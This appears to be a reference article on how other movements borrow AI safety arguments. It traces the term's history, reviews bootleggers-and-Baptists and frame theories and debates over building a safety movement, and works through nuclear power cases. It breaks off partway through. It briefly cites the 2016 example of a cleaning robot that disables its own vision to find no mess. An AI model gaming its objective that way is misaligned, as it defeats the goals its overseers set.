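# The use of AI safety arguments by political and cultural movements with other aims

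## What it means to use AI safety language for another aim

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The field's founders used the name more narrowly, for work to prevent a catastrophe in which AI kills on a vast scale or humanity permanently loses control of machines more capable than itself. Their arguments now appear in disputes that began over other issues. Residents fighting a data center (a building full of the computers that run AI) cite the dangers of AI, and so do labor unions, state attorneys general, religious leaders and partisans in the culture war. Some of these people sincerely fear the dangers they cite, while others may be using a respectable argument for something they already wanted.

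Two labels come up often in these disputes. NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", means opposition to a project because of its location. A NIMBY opponent of a data center would not object to the same building in another county. Technopessimism is the view that a technology, or modern technology in general, does more harm than good and that society should therefore limit it. Both positions have sincere supporters, but neither depends on whether AI could escape human control. This raises the question of why someone who holds one of them would argue as though it did.

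### How the name began and how it widened

Concern about AI safety predates the term. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces the organized form of this concern to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, brought the same concerns to many readers with his book *Superintelligence*.

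The phrase came from people with this worry. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". They complained that existing work on machine ethics dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or below. Researchers in the new field would design goals for far more capable machines and keep those goals intact while the machines improved themselves. The University of Louisville, in *Heading off catastrophe*, credits Yampolskiy, who teaches there, with coining the term. MIRI (2014) used "AI safety engineering" in the same sense.

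Soon afterwards, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave AI safety a more ordinary meaning. It covered accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. Its running example was an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that route is quicker, or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The paper supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects but treated these as separate problems.

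Governments have grouped different concerns under "safety". According to *Contesting AI Safety* in Tech Policy Press, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems", and the 2023 executive order on AI extended safety to civil rights, disruption of work and biological weapons. Online platforms had long run "trust and safety" departments to deal with pornography, racism and harassment, and chatbots brought that usage into AI, along with child protection. The term has also come to cover national security, to the point where some institutions have replaced "safety" with "security" in their names.

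The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe three rival conceptions of AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?* The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI. The catastrophic conception limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems. The engineering conception includes work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. They recommend the broadest conception, partly because they think the narrower ones keep useful experts out of policy discussions.

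Whether a campaigner is borrowing the language of AI safety depends on which conception of AI safety one adopts. Surveys of AI harm that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on include economic inequality and the energy used to train models. A campaigner against AI's electricity use is therefore already talking about AI safety under the broadest conception, but borrowing the term under the catastrophic one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from even the broadest conception questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

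### Who took the name from whom

The best-known account of other groups taking over the term "AI safety" is *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, by the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor (2025). According to Landau-Taylor, most people who feared extinction from AI first called themselves AI safety advocates. Factions "with concerns smaller than human extinction" then adopted the name. He lists people worried about misinformation and biased algorithms, Hollywood unions protecting jobs, and moralists who dislike machine-made entertainment. He argues that these factions wanted the name because the extinction camp had the most sophisticated arguments and the most eminent scientists. The camp avoided a public fight over the name and switched to "AI alignment", meaning the work of making an AI system's goals match human ones. Outsiders adopted that term too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI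 notkilleveryoneism", which was too blunt for other groups to adopt, but it did not catch on.

Landau-Taylor knows the movement firsthand (he describes questioning its leaders in 2013), but he sympathizes with neither side. He calls the extinction camp "Doomers", thinks its strategy hopeless, and describes all the factions as seeking to cripple AI through "weaponized regulation". In his passage on the names, he gives no dates and cites no campaign that adopted one. A commenter from inside the movement supports part of his account, recalling the "notkilleveryoneism" effort with approval under *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

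David Krueger, who has long been among the researchers worried that AI could cause human extinction, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that this group was itself responsible for broadening the term "AI safety". He thinks they adopted it around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by placing it beside problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to call their own work AI safety. Some in the group then promoted the term "existential safety" to set their concern apart again. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early example, is a research agenda that openly leaves "non-existential safety and social issues" aside.

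The meaning of "alignment" shifted in a similar way, though unions and moralists had little to do with it. Krueger's sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, dates the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 only continued text, so users had to prompt it cleverly to get a translation or summary. Alignment techniques turned such models into products by teaching them to follow instructions. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what its users want. If Krueger is right, the extinction camp lost the term "safety" partly through its own recruiting and "alignment" through commercial success. His account is one participant's memory, but *Concrete Problems* is consistent with it, and Landau-Taylor offers nothing as specific in support of the opposing view.

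People in AI ethics and in safety engineering make the opposite complaint. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published the editorial *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in *Science*. Lazar describes it, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety*, as a case against a narrow technical approach and for one that studies AI within the social systems around it. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the research institute Data & Society, adds that safety engineers had long worked this way. The list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), in which Raji and Dobbe compared three of the 2016 problems with failures of real systems and found dimensions that the original framework had missed. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits teams in "Responsible AI" with algorithmic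 audits and with red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle what AI safety covers by counting papers on different topics. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following citations, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and only a few papers discussed extinction directly. They conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary technological safety, and that equating it with preventing extinction excludes researchers, misleads the public and leads people who doubt the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures.

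The count shows that much engineering work fits under the name "AI safety", but it is weaker evidence about who used the name first. One search term was "robust", which brings in papers on noisy data whether or not the researchers saw their work as AI safety. The search also stopped in November 2023 and left out the online forums where the extinction camp does much of its writing, a limit that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

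Khlaaf and West (2025) make the harshest version of this criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, where they call the change in what "safety" means "safety revisionism". In engineering, they explain, safety means freedom from risk that society will not tolerate, so somebody has to set the limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting stays within such a limit. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now use the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a risk limit or a setting. They fear that using familiar language this way will make it easier to put unreliable systems into weapons and critical infrastructure. Their objection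 is strong for AI inside a known kind of machine, but weaker for loss of human control, because there is no accident record from which to calculate a rate.

Each side has part of the history right. The term "AI safety" began with people worried about superhuman machines, but engineers had used the word "safety" decades earlier, and Yampolskiy and Fox took "safety engineering" from them. Each side also accuses the other of serving a hidden purpose. Critics in the press say that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed that argument and found no evidence for one of its main claims, that such talk drives investment in AI. They argue that ChatGPT explains the rise in both the talk and the investment. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute,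 which campaigns on extinction risk, so the rebuttal also comes from an interested party.

### What makes a safety argument borrowed

A borrowed safety argument is one that a person makes mainly to win a demand they would press even if the danger disappeared. This definition concerns the person's reasons, so a borrowed argument can still be sound. It applies to any group, so a company that invokes catastrophe to obtain rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow is borrowing as much as a union that uses safety arguments to win its own demands.

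A group with sincere concerns about several harms can look the same from outside as one using safety arguments for another aim. A nurses' union might oppose a diagnostic program because it will eliminate jobs and because it misses tumors. If the program stopped missing tumors, the union would still object because of the jobs. A more telling test is whether the union would keep asking for trials of the program if the jobs were protected. It would if it also feared for patients, but not if it had raised the missed tumors only to protect jobs.

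Groups with different aims can also ally openly. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) urged people who fear catastrophe and people who care about present harms to support the same measures, "each for their own reasons", including independent audits, public tracking of AI incidents and clear liability. Neither group in such an alliance has to profess the other's fears. This distinguishes it from what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", in which one group makes the moral case for a rule and another profits from it.

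People can also persuade an audience in terms it accepts, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016. They judged that talk of superintelligence led to imprecise speculation, so they wrote for machine-learning researchers about cleaning robots, and said openly that they expected the same problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. Their choice of examples didn't change their aim, since a solution to the robot's misbehavior would have been progress on the problem they cared about.

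### Four signs of borrowing

Observers can't see people's motives, but they can check what people ask for, when they began asking for it, and what else they say. The four signs below are a working tool and don't come from any of the works above.

1. The remedy does not fit the stated danger. Compare what the bill or petition would do with the harm it describes.
2. The demand is older than the danger. Look for the same demand in earlier campaigns, with another reason attached.
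3. The demand survives when someone answers the danger. Watch what happens after a concession.
4. The speaker elsewhere denies the danger. Read what the same person tells other audiences.

In an invented example, a homeowners' association in the town of Harrow Creek opposes a data center on the meadow behind its members' houses. Its leaflet warns that AI may soon escape human control and asks the county to refuse the building permit. Refusing the permit would move the computers to the next county without making any AI model safer. Six years earlier, when the plan was for a parcel depot, the association had also asked the county to keep the meadow empty. The developer then signs a binding promise to rent only to a bank, for storing records, but the association still opposes the project. Its chairman tells a local radio station that AI is a fad that will never amount to anything.

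All four signs are present, and borrowing is the most likely explanation, but each sign could also be innocent. A county cannot license AI models, so a homeowner who truly fears them can only fight the permit, and may hope that enough refusals across the country will slow the industry. The depot campaign shows that the neighbors had one reason to object before they gained a second. They may reject the bank because of the noise, or because they doubt that the promise will outlast the first tenant. The chairman may have changed his mind since the interview, or may never have shared the fears of the neighbor who wrote the leaflet.

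Some of these signs are stronger than others. Persistence after a concession comes closest to the definition, because an observer can see that the person still presses the demand once the safety concern has been met. It is hard to find, since hardly anyone can offer a complete answer to a danger such as loss of control. A flat denial is the most direct evidence of belief, but only for the person who made it. The absence of these signs also proves little, because a careful borrower can choose a new demand and a remedy that fits the danger, and never contradict himself.

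The homeowners have another defense, which holds even if their motives were not innocent. Mixed motives are normal in democratic politics. Citizens may support a measure for any reason they like, and if the leaflet's warning is true, it remains true no matter who printed it. Calling the argument borrowed can also be a way to dismiss neighbors without answering them. This defense supports the homeowners' right to speak and the truth of what they say, but it is a weaker answer to a reader who believed the leaflet, gave up her evenings to the campaign because she feared losing control of AI, and helped keep a meadow empty.

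## Theories of why groups with different aims share one argument

The homeowners of Harrow Creek acted alone, but a law usually needs support from several groups, which often make the same argument while wanting different things. Economists, sociologists and people inside the AI safety field explain this differently. They disagree mostly about how well the allied groups understand one another, and so about what would break up the alliance.

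### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists grew out of his work reviewing proposed federal regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls that he expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a bit, and companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that industry and labor both want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and the loss of profits or jobs. His model case was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for it on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competitors.

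Yandle was building on the work of George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. They most want the state to keep rivals out. Cash from the state is less attractive, because every new firm that enters the industry takes a share of it. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railroads over short distances, and the limits tended to be stricter in states where rail hauls were short. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad between them.

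The Texas rule is hard to explain as a safety measure, but safety could account for the wider pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. They also fault Stigler for assuming that private gain and public benefit conflict, when one rule can serve both, and they point to the many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Their first objection applies to AI as well, since a group that gains from a safety rule may still have wanted it for safety.

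In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle (1999) presents his theory as a footnote to Stigler, who had not explained why the rules an industry favors so often come with a moral argument. In his account, neither moral appeals nor campaign money alone produces a lasting rule. The "Baptists", who supply the moral argument, make the rule respectable and later watch over its enforcement, while the "bootleggers", who stand to profit from it, spend part of their expected profits on getting it passed.

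This account predicts that a rule's details will show who wanted it. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling liquor on Sunday but not a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of a cleaner product. Yandle's other clues include stricter limits for new plants than old ones and exemptions for existing firms.

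Yandle's 1999 article also describes bootleggers who make the moral case themselves. In the late 1990s, members of Congress from oil-producing areas attacked a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn ethanol. The corn growers' association responded by praising ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived. The growers had wanted the money before they mentioned the climate, which is one of the signs of a borrowed argument. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) drew on her years in government and found that the alliance turns up everywhere, but that the winning moral argument can change greatly from one administration to the next. If so, people who borrow arguments are likely to change them when the government changes.

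Yandle's bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains less about mass politics. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* observes that voters do not appear in his 1983 article. His bootleggers also seek money, which is easier to measure than a homeowner's desire for a quiet street or a politician's desire for a fight with Silicon Valley.

### Andreessen's version

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, used the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory against people calling for AI regulation. He said he wrote his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay argues that sincere Baptists provide cover for bootleggers, who then get the captured regulators and protection from competition they want. He cites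 the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, as a precedent. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

Andreessen then stretches the term to cover anyone who receives a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI. He says such people are probably bootleggers too, and names AI safety experts and AI ethicists as examples. This discards the most useful part of Yandle's theory, which is that a bootlegger profits from the rule, so the rule's wording can reveal his interest. A researcher's grant does not depend on whether a licensing law exempts existing companies. If being paid to hold a view were enough, an investor in AI who argues against regulating it would also be a bootlegger. Andreessen accepts that attacking motives is not enough, and he also disputes the danger itself, arguing that software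 is not alive and has no goals.

Yandle applies his own theory to AI more carefully in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems, and Microsoft and Google soon endorsed regulation too. Yandle thinks licensing could protect the companies already in the lead, but he allows that Altman's appeal may be altruistic, since nobody can know. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also considers many safety advocates sincere, but argues that their sincerity makes no difference to a small company that cannot afford to comply. By contrast, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear.

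The theory fits licensing better than it fits the fight over data centers. R Street also cites proposals for a national pause on data-center construction as moral cover for incumbents, but it doesn't explain how companies that need more computers would profit from the pause.

### Conflationary alliances

Bootleggers know that their aims differ from the Baptists'. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and co-author of the ARCHES agenda on existential safety, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance whose members do not realize how much they differ. They unite behind a claim such as "X is important" while meaning different things by X. More people can join when X has more possible meanings.

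The shared term also stays vague because defining it threatens to split the alliance into factions, each attached to its own meaning. Members therefore tend to resist anyone who insists on a definition, some deliberately and others out of habit. Groups that accept precise definitions break apart sooner, so the groups that remain are the ones that don't. A person who asks exactly what the term means may therefore irritate allies, even when nobody has planned to keep it vague.

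Critch's evidence concerns consciousness. Between 2008 and 2018 he talked to about 30 people, mostly academics, for one to three hours each, and asked what they noticed in themselves when they said they were conscious. He kept few notes, but recalls 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, and the sense of where one's body is. More than 80 percent of the people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Readers objected that Critch had produced some of the variety himself by steering people away from simple synonyms such as "experience", on which they might have agreed.

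He lists "safety" and "alignment" among other words that may work this way, but doesn't argue the point. A parent, a truck driver and a researcher who fears extinction can all agree that AI must be safe, and they will discover their disagreement only when somebody drafts a bill. The public quarrel over the term "AI safety" fits his account only partly, since a strong conflationary alliance would have kept it quiet. His account probably describes crowds and petition signers better than professionals who debate the term as part of their work.

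The open alliance that Arnold and Toner proposed avoids this weakness because its members have already stated their differences, so a definition would not threaten the alliance.

### Frame bridging

Sociologists who study protest regard this behavior as ordinary organizing. Erving Goffman used the term "frame" for a scheme that people use to recognize and label events. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how movements align their frames with those of possible recruits, drawing on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. In frame bridging, a movement connects two compatible outlooks that have had no organization in common, as an AI safety group would by writing to members of a privacy association about uncontrolled AI agents. In frame extension, a movement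 takes up causes that were incidental to its aims because recruits care about them, as a campaign about extinction would by adding the issue of electricity bills.

Groups can come to share an argument without deceit or confusion, but they are likely to disagree later about causes and remedies. In their review *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose members agreed about the danger but quarreled bitterly over its source. Some blamed runaway technology, while others blamed capitalism, the defense industry, moral decline or one of the superpowers. Members' diagnosis of a problem tends to limit the solutions they will consider reasonable. People who think greedy executives are the problem with AI will want different laws from people who think nobody knows how to control it.

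Bridging also doesn't guarantee that a movement will grow as broad as its rhetoric. *Scope Mismatch* (2021) compared campaigns against American military sites and found that similar bridging produced movements of very different sizes. Some adopted internationalist rhetoric but remained local. A campaign against one data center could likewise warn of human extinction and remain local, and its small scale would not prove that its members were insincere.

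*What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that protesters take up frames about everyday life more readily than abstract, technical or distant ones, and prefer a specific culprit to a general cause. Loss of control over a future machine is abstract, technical and distant, and its cause is partly a race that no single company can stop. A lost job or a noisy building fits protesters' preferences much better.

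### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this difference would ruin a popular AI safety movement. He published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book for a general audience. Leicht argues that arguments about losing control of AI have appeared in national magazines without becoming a political platform, so organizers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or inequality, or who dislike technology companies. The message would have to be simple enough to suit them all.

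A movement also needs a stable demand, because members commit to specific requests and may see any change as betrayal. But AI policy has to change often to stay useful. Leicht gives the examples of a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and a legal threshold set at 10^25 calculations for training a model. A movement built around either would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different motives behind one fixed goal and could not move them on to another. The measures that safety groups were then requesting, such as protection for whistleblowers, were too modest to draw large protests.

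Members would also have no way to see whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even increase that risk, as when a company stops releasing its best models and uses them only internally. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

Leicht concludes that such a movement would drift toward the concerns that had brought people in, because leaders with no firm demand and no measure of success would find those easier to campaign on. Politicians could then satisfy the public's wish for AI regulation with laws that do little about catastrophe. He expects this even if everyone involved is sincere.

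Leicht sees two further drawbacks. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the opposition looked like genuine public feeling. If safety organizations had been cultivating that opposition beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. The second drawback involves the radical flank effect, the change that a movement's most extreme members cause in support for its moderates. Leicht reads the research as showing that militants can help moderates if the public can clearly tell them apart, which he thinks is unlikely when both take money from the same funders.

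He wants narrow organizations instead of a movement, each speaking for one constituency on its own issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned on laws against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent workers or artists. A narrow group is harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest.

This alternative could still expose the groups to the accusation Leicht hopes to avoid, that they are manufactured, and he doesn't resolve this difficulty. He sees it as an advantage that outsiders wouldn't identify the groups as primarily concerned with AI safety, and he expects the groups to provide "cloud cover and political muscle" in policy fights. If safety funders paid for them with that purpose in mind, critics could make that accusation, and could also say that people who fear extinction were borrowing the language of child protection.

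### The reply from the broad coalition

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) answers Leicht by name, arguing that extinction risk may need allies to get onto the agenda at all, whereas Leicht fears that allies will push it off. The article argues that experts' private access to officials and executives has not produced the regulation they wanted. Public support is also limited. A protest focused on the AI race, held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in one 2025 poll.

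Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass some AI legislation regardless and that organized constituencies will shape it. He expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these issues the symptoms, and describes the disease as a small group of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can restrain. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction, and that advocates need to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

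Sherman's side roads work only if people who join over jobs or data centers also come to support measures against catastrophe. Leicht expects these recruits to change the movement instead. Ketelaars's finding supports both views, since it explains why everyday grievances draw people to a protest and why the protest might never move beyond them. A good test would be to follow recruits who joined over jobs and see whether they back a safety measure that saves no jobs, but neither side offers such evidence. McCoy's diagnosis is also incomplete, because making executives accountable would not by itself show them how to control a superhuman machine.

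Events have given some support to Leicht's worry about association. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer draws a different conclusion from the risk of violence, arguing that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. Leicht told Transformer that there is a large gap between the small community of insiders and everybody else, and that he has no solution to it.

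### Hackers or environmentalists

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had worried about the culture of AI safety two years before Leicht wrote. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI development, he sketched two futures for the field. In one, it comes to resemble early hacker culture. The brightest young researchers join because its members know the models best, and when the public demands regulation, competent people are ready to run the new institutions. In the other, the field becomes like environmentalism. It reaches more people but repels many experts, and some members exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support. The resulting laws have many gaps because the movement cared mainly about making a statement. Ngo compared activists who oppose useful safety research to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

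Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and he did not ask anyone to stop advocating a pause. Critics replied that his argument depended mostly on the caricature. One reversed it, describing hackers who make slow progress on small problems while their enthusiasm draws talent into building stronger models, and environmentalists who assemble a coalition that wins national laws and moves hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo answered that money speeds up solar power more easily than alignment research, where progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a constraint. A former organizer of the Fridays for Future climate protests said that activists and scientists there had supported each other, though he conceded the mistake over nuclear power. Others pointed out that the field could adopt activists' true beliefs and reject the rest. After a reader raised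 the issue, Ngo disclosed that his employer had an interest in the outcome.

However, in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that Transformer describes, Ngo also criticized the field for putting fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image. He said outsiders could not easily tell whether the field was acting on its stated motives or seeking power.

### A worked example

A small voting example shows how an alliance can work smoothly and still do little about catastrophe. All its numbers are illustrative. A legislature has 99 members in three equal groups, so any two groups form a majority. One group fears catastrophe, another opposes data centers, and the third represents labor. They are considering four measures:

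- **License:** no company may release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, until independent testers clear it. This cuts catastrophic risk by 20 percent.
- **Building halt:** nobody may build a data center for two years. This cuts the risk by 5 percent.
- **Label:** chatbots must identify themselves as machines. This cuts the risk by 1 percent.
- **Job rules:** employers must retrain workers whom AI replaces. This leaves the risk unchanged.

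| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | License | Label | Building halt | Job rules |
| Data centers | Building halt | Label | License | Job rules |
| Labor | Job rules | Label | License | Building halt |

Each group would rather pass either of its top two measures than pass nothing, and would rather pass nothing than either of the other two. The label is the only measure that all three groups accept. It also beats every rival by 66 votes to 33 in a direct contest. Against the license, for example, it wins the votes of the data-center and labor groups. The legislature passes the label and gives up 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk reduction that the license offered. If members then feel they have dealt with AI, the label may also keep them from passing a stronger bill later, a danger the writer Andy Masley has stressed.

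The result reverses if the labor group comes to prefer the license to the label, making its order job rules, license, label, building halt. The license then beats the label by 66 to 33, with votes from the catastrophe and labor groups, and beats the other two measures by the same margin. The same swap by the data-center group would also be enough. The catastrophe group cannot reverse the result by changing its own ranking, because it already puts the license first and the other two groups outvote it.

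The labor group might make the swap because its members have come to fear catastrophe, as Sherman hopes. It might also do so as part of a bargain, for instance if the license required testers to report on jobs. The two sides wouldn't need to share a belief, but the bargain would end if either side broke it.

Leicht's drift can undo the victory by changing the catastrophe group itself. Suppose the group grows by recruiting people who mainly dislike chatbots, and in the next election its 33 seats go to members who prefer the label to the license. The labor group still supports the license, but the label now wins by 66 to 33.

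## Case histories from earlier technologies and driverless cars

Leicht and his critics disagree about what happens to a safety cause when people with other aims take it up. The politics of AI is too recent to settle the question, but older disputes have longer records. In five disputes over earlier technologies or building projects, and one over driverless cars, people with other aims used safety arguments. The record of each gives some idea of what rule followed and what happened to the experts.

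### Nuclear power

In 1958 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) began acquiring Bodega Head, a peninsula fifty miles north of San Francisco, where it later announced a nuclear power plant. The Sierra Club, a conservation group that had begun as a society of hikers and climbers, objected that the site was beautiful. No public agency had a duty to protect the view, and the president of the state's utilities commission replied that the location was usually up to the company.

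David Pesonen, a young editor on the club's staff, concluded that arguments about scenery could not defeat PG&E and proposed casting doubt on the plant's safety instead. *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992) reports that the club's directors would not challenge government experts and that one director considered Pesonen an extremist. He left to run the campaign himself. Pesonen thought economic growth was California's real problem, and he wanted local people, not a small group of specialists, to make decisions about technology. When a marine biologist on his side gave honest testimony that hurt the campaign, Pesonen told him it would have helped to be unscrupulous for once.

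The club had recently argued that nuclear power could replace dams in wild canyons. Harold Bradley, a former president of the club, asked how strong that argument would sound in the next fight over a dam if the club now called reactors dangerous.

Other opponents at Bodega were simply afraid. A reactor accident at Windscale in England had contaminated milk in 1957, and creameries in Sonoma County agreed to pay the campaign's legal expenses. Pesonen had turned to safety for tactical reasons, but he was right that the site was unsafe. An earthquake fault ran through the pit PG&E had dug for the reactor. The company withdrew in 1964.

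Advocates of nuclear power often quote the opponents of those years against themselves. In *Atomic Humanism as Radical Innovation*, a speech to the American Nuclear Society, Shellenberger (2017) quoted a secret memo in which the Sierra Club's new executive director wrote that a campaign on the hazards of nuclear power would "supply a rationale for increasing regulation" and add to the industry's costs. If the wording is accurate, this is close to a confession, but Shellenberger gave no date or reference and left out words from the middle of the passage.

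He also quoted an unnamed opponent as writing that campaigners "use the most emotional issue you can find". The opponent was Doris Sloan, who organized residents at Bodega, and Wellock quotes her at greater length. She was recalling that most people in the county cared little about the politics, and that "safety was clearly the issue" for them. Her remark shows that she chose her strongest theme as an organizer and that the public's fear was sincere.

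The Sierra Club itself was slow to oppose nuclear power. In 1966 its board accepted a PG&E reactor at Diablo Canyon, farther south, to save a stretch of sand dunes. As late as 1972 the directors twice voted not to oppose the technology. They changed their minds after hearings held by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the industry. The hearings examined the emergency system meant to flood an overheating core with water, and revealed that the commission's assurances rested on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. Then, in November 1973, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a large fault about two and a half miles from the Diablo Canyon site. The designers had believed the nearest was twenty miles away.

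The Sierra Club's 1974 resolution went beyond safety. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) records that the club opposed new reactors until governments had dealt with accidents, waste and the theft of weapons material, and also with "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". No safety device could satisfy the demand about growth. That demand is missing from the policy that a committee of the Sierra Club (2024) asked the board to reaffirm, which lists only safety problems and adequate regulation as conditions. In 2023 the club's local leaders also called nuclear power "too costly", a complaint that would be hard to reconcile with any earlier hope of raising the cost.

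#### The exposure rule

Critics of nuclear regulation single out the rule that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. It requires a plant that already meets the legal dose limit to reduce exposure further where the benefit justifies the expense. The idea came from radiation-protection specialists in the 1950s, before the campaign against reactors began. The AEC wrote an early version, "as low as practicable", into its regulations in 1970.

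In 1975 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added a rule that operators had to install equipment to reduce routine releases if it cost no more than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented among people living within 50 miles. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. An operator would have to install a filter that cost $50,000 and prevented 100 person-rem a year, because that works out to $500 per person-rem. If the same filter cost $500,000 a year, or $5,000 per person-rem, the operator could leave it out.

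Opponents of ALARA say it sets no level at which exposure is low enough, because any reduction the industry can afford begins to look reasonable. The 1975 price partly answers this objection, but it covered only one kind of equipment. ALARA concerns everyday exposure, whereas the disputes over cooling systems and earthquakes concerned accidents, so blaming ALARA for the whole cost of nuclear safety confuses two sets of rules. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes a new commission, complete by the start of 2026, with a mandate to rebuild the agency's rules.

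#### What made reactors expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), an MIT study, examined 50 years of American data. Changes in safety rules explained some of the excess cost, but MIT News reported that they were only one of many causes. The study also found that plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design, even though experience should have made them cheaper.

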